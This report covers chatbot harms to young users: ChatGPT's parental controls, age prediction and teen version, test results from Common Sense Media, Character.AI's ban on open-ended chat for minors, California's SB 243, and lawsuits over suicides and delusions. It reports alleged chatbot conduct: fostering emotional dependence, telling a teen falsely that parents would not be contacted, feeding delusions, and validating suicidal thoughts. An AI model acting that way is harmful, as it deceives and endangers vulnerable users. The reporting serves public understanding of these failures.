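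OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring the last two versions of GPT-4o from its API, instead of the usual six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. But OpenAI gave the same short notice for GPT-4.1 on the same day, so it was probably not acting on a concern specific to GPT-4o.

Safety and low usage probably both contributed to GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI officials may have wanted to move people off the model because of the harm, but the August protest had shown that removing it would anger users. By January, far fewer people were using it, partly because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and limited GPT-4o to subscribers, so the company could remove it with less backlash. If safety had been enough by itself, OpenAI would have had little reason to bring GPT-4o back in August or to give two weeks' notice in January.

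OpenAI's internal records could show how much each reason counted. Usage figures for all the models retired on February 13 would show whether OpenAI held GPT-4o to the same standard as the others. If GPT-4o was much more popular than models OpenAI kept, low usage would be a poor explanation for retiring it. Drafts of the announcement might show whether someone removed a reference to safety, and minutes from autumn 2025 might show whether executives compared rates of harm from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 before choosing a date. The families' lawyers can request such records during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence.

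## Parental controls and age limits, September 2025 to late 2026

While OpenAI was deciding what to do about GPT-4o, it and Character.AI also made changes that applied only to minors. OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to anyone aged 13 or over and added parental controls, age prediction and a teen version with extra protections. Character.AI closed its main feature, open-ended chat, to everyone under 18. Both approaches work only if the company can tell which users are minors.

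### How ChatGPT's parental controls work

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the controls start once the other person accepts. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and switch off voice mode, memory or image generation. The parent can also stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations.

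Linking also turned on a filter that reduced graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Parents could turn it off, but teenagers could not.

Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI's systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what they find. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the company aims to do this within an hour.

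Human review reduces false alarms. The classifier can flag uncertain cases because reviewers discard most of the errors before a parent gets an alert. But review takes time and staff, and reviewers never see conversations that the classifier missed.

By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also listed alerts about disordered eating and about accounts the company had permanently closed over violence. An alert names the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. Quiet hours are off by default, while voice mode, image generation and, in most places, memory are on. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets the content filter and the alerts, but few other limits.

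Such alerts might have reached Adam Raine's parents, but only if he had agreed to link his account. A teenager can unlink at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent. A teenager can link to only one parent, so separated parents cannot both receive alerts.

OpenAI's announcements of the controls don't include the number of families that have linked accounts, but uptake may well be low. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* said that parental controls, particularly on social media, don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

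The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025. It found weaknesses in age checks, delays in enforcement, and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A year later, OpenAI was still warning parents that a changed setting might apply only to new conversations, so it might not protect a teenager who returned to the same long conversation every night.

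### Estimating who is under 18

Parental controls help only the families who use them, so OpenAI also began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late 2026, adds to these signals the general topics a user discusses.

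If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies the teen protections. OpenAI says ChatGPT also applies them when there is too little information about the user's age or the estimate is uncertain.

Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Soon after the rollout began, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reported that some adults were stuck in the teen version. Many were bothered less by the extra step than by having to hand over more personal information to correct OpenAI's mistake.

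In January, OpenAI said the system would reach the European Union within weeks. The technology site Notebookcheck found that the help page still contained the same promise on August 18. The page may have been out of date, but if it was accurate, European teenagers who claimed to be adults had gone seven more months without this check.

The only known error rate for classifying users by age comes from a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would give about 12 million of them the adult version. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely. Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's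 planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that some people inside the company also worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Judging the system also requires knowing how often it mistakes adults for minors. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 900 million adults, and the system correctly identifies 88% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The teen version would then have 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users would be there by mistake. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging more doubtful cases, but would also inconvenience more adults. The effect of its promise to choose the safer version when it is "not confident" therefore depends heavily on how much confidence it requires.

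Mistakes about a user's age can also end a parent's oversight. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a system, still rolling out in late 2026, that automatically moves accounts to the adult version. OpenAI notifies the teenager and any linked parent about a week beforehand, then removes the parental controls. The parent cannot correct a mistake because only the teenager can verify their age, and a 16-year-old who dislikes quiet hours has little reason to.

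### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined many of these protections in ChatGPT for Teens. Users get it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the prediction system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that it covered free and paid personal accounts worldwide except in Australia, where it was due on September 8.

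Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the teen version of ChatGPT as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for teenagers' accounts. It is not a separate app or model. New teenage users see five introductory screens, one of which explains that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics. OpenAI's policy requires minors to have a parent's permission, but the sign-up process does not check for it. ChatGPT asked Common Sense's testers for their age but never for proof of it.

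OpenAI also revised its rules for how models should treat minors. The rules now bar ChatGPT from speaking romantically to teenagers, fostering emotional dependence, or suggesting that it is conscious or can feel. The last two rules go further than a filter for sexual content, which would let through affectionate messages like many of those Sewell Setzer received.

Other changes included reminders to take breaks, alerts about eating disorders, and tools that steer students away from copying homework answers. OpenAI announced the eating-disorder alerts on August 18, but Common Sense found that they did not begin working until September 10. In the meantime, parents who read the announcement could have relied on alerts that did not work.

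### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI had already gone much further, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks.

Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly. It did not admit that its chats had harmed anyone, but its stated reason covers more than bad replies. If the risk comes from a teenager's relationship with a character, neither a better filter nor the separate teen model the company had introduced a year earlier will remove it.

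Minors could keep their accounts and use characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. Character.AI also launched Stories, interactive fiction in which the user makes plot choices. A teenager can still spend hours with a favorite character, but cannot easily confide in it about a bad day at school and get a personal reply.

To enforce the ban, Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools, including Persona. It faces much the same problem as OpenAI, but its users have a stronger reason to lie. A 15-year-old who gives her real age keeps most of ChatGPT's features but loses the one she came for on Character.AI. If she passes as an adult, she gets the adult model, which has fewer protections than the teen version she could use before the ban. The ban may therefore help most teenagers while leaving the most determined ones worse off.

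Character.AI could measure how often minors evade the ban by posing as adults. It knows how many minors were chatting before the ban, how many adult accounts appeared in the weeks afterward, and how many of those accounts used the same devices or favored the same characters as the minors' accounts. A sharp rise in new adult accounts on devices that minors had used would suggest widespread evasion.

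Character.AI's ban restricted the service rather than withdrawing it, because adults kept the same characters and open-ended chat. For teenagers who used the service only to chat, though, the effect was almost the same as a withdrawal. The ban also went much further than anything OpenAI did for minors, who kept open-ended conversation throughout. Character.AI could take this step partly because under-18s made up less than 10% of its users by its own count, which would miss children who had claimed to be adults.

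### What testers found in ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media (2025), published less than a month after parental controls arrived, rated ChatGPT "High Risk." Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated chatbots, including ChatGPT, an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. In October 2026, Common Sense's Youth AI Safety Institute published a much larger test of ChatGPT and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Engadget noted that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute.

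The testers had sent ChatGPT a set of prompts in July and early August. After the launch, they repeated the set on accounts they had confirmed were in the teen version. They used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half before the launch and half after.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that ChatGPT should mention a source of help when responding to 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts. The table shows how it responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

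| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT provided no resource in 26% of cases. Tom Seigel, the institute's executive director, said it should provide one every time, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

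The overall drop from 77% to 74% is too small to show that the teen version made things worse. It amounts to about six prompts out of 201, and a chatbot's answers vary that much by chance. The ten-point drop in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, but OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, and Common Sense acknowledges that it could not separate the effect of an update from that of the teen settings.

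A reply could also fail the test without being dangerous. If ChatGPT told a girl to tell her mother immediately but mentioned no hotline, professional or medical resource, the testers counted the reply as a failure. Clinicians who reviewed the replies considered much of their content sound. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories and told her to see a pediatrician. Common Sense found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests. If the Raines' excerpts are accurate, these replies were much better than those Adam received from GPT-4o.

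The results varied widely by topic. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT provided some resource 88% of the time in both rounds, but the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% after the launch. Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts thought none of those prompts required them.

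ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch, which is more worrying because the referral figures don't capture it. Nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterward. One prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. A useful reply would ask where the friend was. Without such questions, ChatGPT must judge the danger from a single message, which often doesn't contain enough information.

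### Missing alerts and missed ages

Common Sense tested the parental alerts by creating more than a dozen new accounts for four fictional teenagers and linking each account to a parent. No parent received an alert, although the teenagers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It also said that technical errors had prevented some safety features from activating, according to Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026). Common Sense answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and stood by its findings.

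Common Sense concluded that alerts depend on an account's history of troubling conversations and not on how serious a particular disclosure is, because the only four alerts it received came from two accounts that testers had used for weeks. But those accounts had presumably been linked for weeks too, so the three-hour rule could explain part of the pattern. The strongest evidence against OpenAI is the accounts that had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert, though Common Sense did not publish how many there were. OpenAI could settle the matter by checking whether its classifiers flagged those conversations and, if so, what the reviewers decided.

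The alerts that did arrive suggest some progress. Before the launch, one account sent 541 prompts that warranted crisis resources, and the parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts, and the parent received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the conversations continued. In Common Sense's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

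The testers also tried to trigger ChatGPT's age prediction. They registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days discussing puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework across more than 160 chats. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

If each account had a 12% chance of escaping detection, even three accounts would all escape only about once in 580 attempts. The real failure rate for accounts like these is therefore probably much higher than 12%. But these accounts were only days old, and the system relies partly on behavior over time, so it may do better with a child who has used ChatGPT for a year. It is still hard to defend a system that ignores a user's direct statement that she is 13. The Raines describe a similar failure in Adam's case.

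ChatGPT only partly followed the new rules on relationships. It consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play when testers asked for it directly. But when Common Sense repeated 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects, most answers were much the same as before the launch. When told that a teenager's friends were worried about how much the teenager talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same sentence it had written in the earlier round. It reliably suggested talking to an adult when the possible danger came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

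Break reminders did little to limit use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* promised teenagers more frequent reminders. Common Sense saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours moving between chats saw none. Quiet hours worked better because they shut down the app completely, but teenagers could get around them by changing their device's time zone.

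Less than 2% of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, according to figures OpenAI released as Common Sense published its findings. If the service has 100 million users under 18, even 1% would be a million people, and they are the users who most need break reminders.

### Privacy and the loss of access

Age checks affect the privacy of adults as well as children. OpenAI looks for minors by analyzing the behavior of people who have given no sign of being under 18. An adult it mistakes for a minor must either accept the teen version or give Persona a selfie or an ID. OpenAI says that verification is optional, that Persona deletes the images within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. These safeguards reduce the damage a data leak could do, but they don't help an adult who wants the full service and objects to identity checks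 on principle.

Parental alerts could also endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. One of Common Sense's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if he found out. OpenAI says it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager and would sometimes rather raise a false alarm than stay silent. That policy is reasonable when a parent can help, but OpenAI cannot easily know whether a parent is part of the danger. In another test, ChatGPT told a teenager with a linked account that it would not contact their parents, even though alerts were switched on. A teenager who later learned that this was untrue might stop confiding in anyone.

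The companies and their critics also disagree about whether teenagers should have access at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compared keeping them off AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week to learn, find information, build skills or get things done. Common Sense wants OpenAI to shut teenagers out until independent tests confirm that its safety features work.

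OpenAI's argument is strong for homework help but barely covers companionship. According to Common Sense's 2025 assessment, three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, including emotional support. A company could keep homework help and block most companionship, which is roughly what Character.AI tried to do by replacing chat with stories. Separating the two is harder on ChatGPT because a student can ask about algebra and mention feeling hopeless in the same conversation.

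Teenagers who already depend on a chatbot may suffer when they lose it, as adults did when Soulmate closed and when Replika removed erotic role-play. Character.AI gave minors 27 days' notice of its ban and reduced their daily limit during that time, which was gentler than cutting them off overnight. A longer phase-out would have given them more time to adjust but also prolonged the relationships the company wanted to end. Anonymous surveys of affected teenagers before the ban and one and six months after it could show how many felt worse at first, how many recovered, and how many moved to another app.

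## Regulators, states and new lawsuits, September 2025 to December 2026

When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, it said it was responding partly to questions from regulators. Pressure on chatbot companies then grew as California passed a law on companion chatbots, more families sued, and at least ten US states took OpenAI to court over ChatGPT. Most of them wanted better safeguards on a product that would stay in service.

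### Questions from the FTC and two attorneys general

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about how companion chatbots affect children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits, make money from users' engagement, and inform parents of the risks.

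The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A study can lead to a report or a later enforcement case, but it cannot alone force a company to change a product. Even so, Character.AI announced its ban seven weeks after receiving the order.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more direct leverage over OpenAI because they were reviewing its plan to restructure. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they wrote to its board that month, citing reports that linked chatbots to suicides and urging the company to "amplify safety." Both allowed the restructuring in October after OpenAI made commitments on safety oversight. Their letter can't have prompted OpenAI's plan for parental controls, which the company had announced shortly before, but the Raines' lawsuit and an earlier warning from 44 attorneys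 general may have contributed.

### What California's SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some products, such as customer-service bots. A company that offers a companion chatbot in California must:

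- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
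- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

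Most of these duties match patches that companies had already made. Character.AI showed its notice after one hour, and OpenAI already referred suicidal users to crisis lines. The law mainly stops companies from quietly dropping such measures, but it could also expose weak ones. For example, ChatGPT did not remind Common Sense Media's testers to take breaks when they moved between chats, which could be a violation if the law covers ChatGPT and treats separate chats as one continuing interaction.

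The law does little about harms that develop slowly. It has no specific rule on delusions, and its strongest protections for minors apply only to users the company knows are under 18, which gives a company little reason to check users' ages. The annual reports will be hard to interpret because a rise in referrals could mean better detection or more users in distress.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind all users, adults as well as children, every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

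Another California bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable of" encouraging self-harm, providing therapy, having sexually explicit interactions, or validating a child at the expense of accuracy or safety. No current language model could easily meet that standard, because training makes bad replies less likely but not impossible. From 2027, companies would also have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child before allowing access. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, saying it could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

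In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the complaint, sued over Google's Gemini in Santa Clara County, in one of the first tests of SB 243. According to Common Dreams, they allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She did not attempt suicide. Google answered that its search had long shown hotline information when someone might be in crisis, and that it had built the same protections into its AI search features. The court may have to decide whether Gemini, a general assistant that the girl found through a search on a school laptop, counts as a companion chatbot. If it does, the law probably covers ChatGPT as well.

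### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not include the terms, so the public cannot tell whether the companies promised to change their products.

Garcia had asked for several changes to the characters' design, but plaintiffs can give up such requests for money in a private settlement. Character.AI had also closed open-ended chat to minors six weeks earlier, so a settlement term requiring that ban would have changed nothing for users at the time. Such a term could, however, stop the company from reopening the chat to minors when public attention fades.

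Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court never reached the merits of Garcia's claims. The case about a chatbot's design that had progressed furthest therefore produced no verdict for other families to cite.

### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

The next case that could produce such a verdict is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431). Coordination lets one California judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties, which avoids conflicting rulings and repeated demands for the same evidence.

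Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of 12 cases on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). They include the cases of the Raine and Shamblin families, Allan Brooks, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the bank opposed it. They may have worried about delay, since the Raines had sued first and could have reached trial sooner on their own.

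Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordination trial judge was in place. During the pause, OpenAI could not challenge the complaints, and neither side could ask the court to force the other to hand over evidence. Murphy set no trial date and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

The petition for coordination described eight of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful-death suits among them, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of those suits argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the manslaughter law. To make these arguments, the families must connect a company's conduct to laws written with human offenders in mind.

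The proceeding has grown since February. In June, Kristie Carrier of Canada sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, alleging that ChatGPT had validated Alice's suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from using crisis hotlines. Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits already in the proceeding (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). Carrier wants a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically and display clear warnings. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Alice had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

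In its filings, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" and not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families could lose their product liability claims, though they could still argue that OpenAI was negligent.

Recent social media litigation gives the families some encouragement. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a child through addictive design. In June, the judge let the verdict stand, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The ruling is an imperfect guide to chatbot cases because a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its words.

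Plaintiffs who survived may also have difficulty if their injuries were not physical. In December 2025, a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. That decision does not bind a California court, but OpenAI could make a similar argument against plaintiffs like Brooks, whose alleged injuries are mainly psychological.

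Some related cases are proceeding separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. OpenAI argued that the case duplicated the state suit over his mother's death. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both to continue. He reasoned that a chatbot could contribute to a killing and to a suicide in different ways, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

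### The death of Mathias Habib

Most of the lawsuits concern conversations from before OpenAI's main patches. A suit filed in San Francisco in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after those patches, on April 22, 2026.

Mathias Habib's parents say he had occasionally used ChatGPT for nearly three years for help with homework, cameras and hiking routes, and had no history of mental illness. In January 2026, he decided to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months the chatbot steered him toward nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, even though it had information about his age, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His father told KQED that "eudaimonia," a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing"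 appeared 32 times in three sessions. He believes the chats convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer.

Around 2:10 a.m. on March 30, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. His parents received no warning. He died 23 days later, and the family alleges that ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post that night to appear after his death. They say a police investigation found no family conflict and identified prolonged exposure to the philosophical chats as a contributing factor.

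OpenAI said in response to Carrier's suit that it trains its models to direct users to real-world support if they express an intent to harm themselves. It also said it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible.

By March 30, OpenAI had retrained its default model for sensitive conversations, introduced safety routing and parental controls, and begun rolling out age prediction. It had also retired GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Instant from ChatGPT, so Mathias was almost certainly using a newer model that night. OpenAI therefore cannot blame GPT-4o, as it could in the Wan family's case. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the suit to join the coordinated proceeding, which it describes as concerning GPT-4o's design. A judge may need to treat this suit differently from the earlier cases.

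If the family's account is accurate, the patches failed at two points. They did not interrupt a gradual change in a teenager's view of life, which is understandable because a single question about Nietzsche is harmless. It is harder to excuse the lack of an alert after he asked explicitly about suicide. A warning then would have given his parents more than three weeks to act. But parental alerts are optional and work only on linked accounts. The family may never have turned them on, a classifier may have missed the message, or a reviewer may have dismissed it.

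The case cannot show whether the patches reduced deaths overall, because a bereaved family would have the same reason to sue even if the patches had prevented nine out of ten deaths. It also cannot show what Mathias would have done without ChatGPT, and his parents' lawyers chose which details to publish first. The complete conversations and OpenAI's moderation records would show much more, including what ChatGPT replied on March 30 and whether his account had teen protections.

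The family wants ChatGPT restricted for children until independent tests verify its safety, after which OpenAI could restore access.

### Ten states sue over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, accusing the company of giving minors information about self-harm and of failing to flag conversations involving school shooters. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13, OpenAI's minimum age, use ChatGPT.

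On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the filings, shared lawyers and used many identical passages. They mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

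OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). (California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns how OpenAI tested autonomous AI agents, not how ChatGPT treats its users.)

Oregon sued on November 17 for at least $2.035 billion. It brought two claims under its consumer protection law, along with negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). The state wants the court to order OpenAI to:

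- stop misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT and ChatGPT for Teens;
- disclose the harms its products pose to children;
- introduce effective age checks and safeguards against harmful content;
- provide parental controls and alerts that "function as represented."

The sum will be difficult to justify because it depends on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it, not on how many it has injured. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported that Attorney General Dan Rayfield also acknowledged that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. OpenAI said it would keep working with experts on safeguards and supported policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company."

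The claim about misleading parents is stronger because Oregon can check it by testing the product. If OpenAI advertised alerts that did not work, as Common Sense Media's tests suggest, the state doesn't need to prove that the missing alerts caused a death. Oregon is thus using OpenAI's patches as evidence against the company. Its complaint cites the launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a sign that OpenAI pursued young users when it should have pulled back.

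This approach could make companies test their safeguards more carefully before announcing them. But a company can also satisfy an order against misleading claims by claiming less, without changing the chatbot. Oregon's request for safeguards that work therefore matters more for children's safety than its request for accurate advertising.

Several suits also concern violence. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. According to Oregon's complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's conversations and its reviewers recommended telling the police, but its leaders refused. OpenAI has said the account did not meet its threshold for a police referral at the time. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says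 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Whether anyone has ordered a chatbot closed

No US court or regulator is publicly known to have ordered a company to withdraw a chatbot model or bar minors from one. In the nearest example, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13, 2026, to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked until at least May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend alleges that GPT-4o fed his delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports, which he sent to her family and colleagues.

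OpenAI said it had suspended the account five days before the order, after learning of the situation. But the woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system had already shut the account in August 2025, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. If so, the reviewer mistook a correct warning for a false alarm.

Regulators elsewhere have acted more forcefully. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The following month it issued a similar order against ChatGPT, mainly over privacy. OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. Both orders used data protection law, so the authority did not have to prove that a chatbot had made anyone ill.

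Data law could also lead to a withdrawal in the United States. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent, and agreed to delete the algorithms it had built from that data. The plaintiffs in the October suits make a related claim about ChatGPT, though deleting a large language model would be a far more drastic remedy.

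A settlement that limits how minors use ChatGPT seems more likely. Oregon recently reached a $125 million settlement with Meta that limits children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, blocks access overnight and stops notifications during school hours, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). Similar terms for ChatGPT would have blocked a chat at 2:10 a.m., but only if OpenAI knew the user was a child.

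## Why these harms led to patches, and what that says about failures that are hard to see

AI companies have corrected some chatbot failures within hours and others only after more than a year. The table compares six cases, with times counted from the first known sign of trouble, which sometimes came before the company learned of it. A dash means the company took no such step.

| Case | First known signal | First patch | Restriction | Rollback or withdrawal |
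|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Offensive posts after launch | – | – | Within 24 hours |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Inaccurate images spread online | – | – | Within a week |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | Antisemitic replies, July 8 | Within 4 days | – | Same day, temporary |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users' complaints, April 25 | 2 days | – | 3 days |
| Delusions among ChatGPT users | Emails to executives, March 2025 | About 5 months | About 5 months | About 11 months |
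| Sewell Setzer's death | February 28, 2024 | About 8 months | About 21 months | – |

OpenAI made the first patches for delusions in August 2025, when it added break reminders and made GPT-5 the default model. The restriction came the same month, when it limited GPT-4o to paying users. The last column includes GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, although OpenAI never gave harm as the reason.

How long Character.AI took to respond depends heavily on when the count starts. It announced its suicide pop-up about eight months after Sewell died and one day after his mother sued. The company may not have known about his conversations for much of those eight months. Ignorance cannot explain the next 13 months, when it tried milder measures before closing open-ended chat to minors.

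### Failures that companies reversed within days

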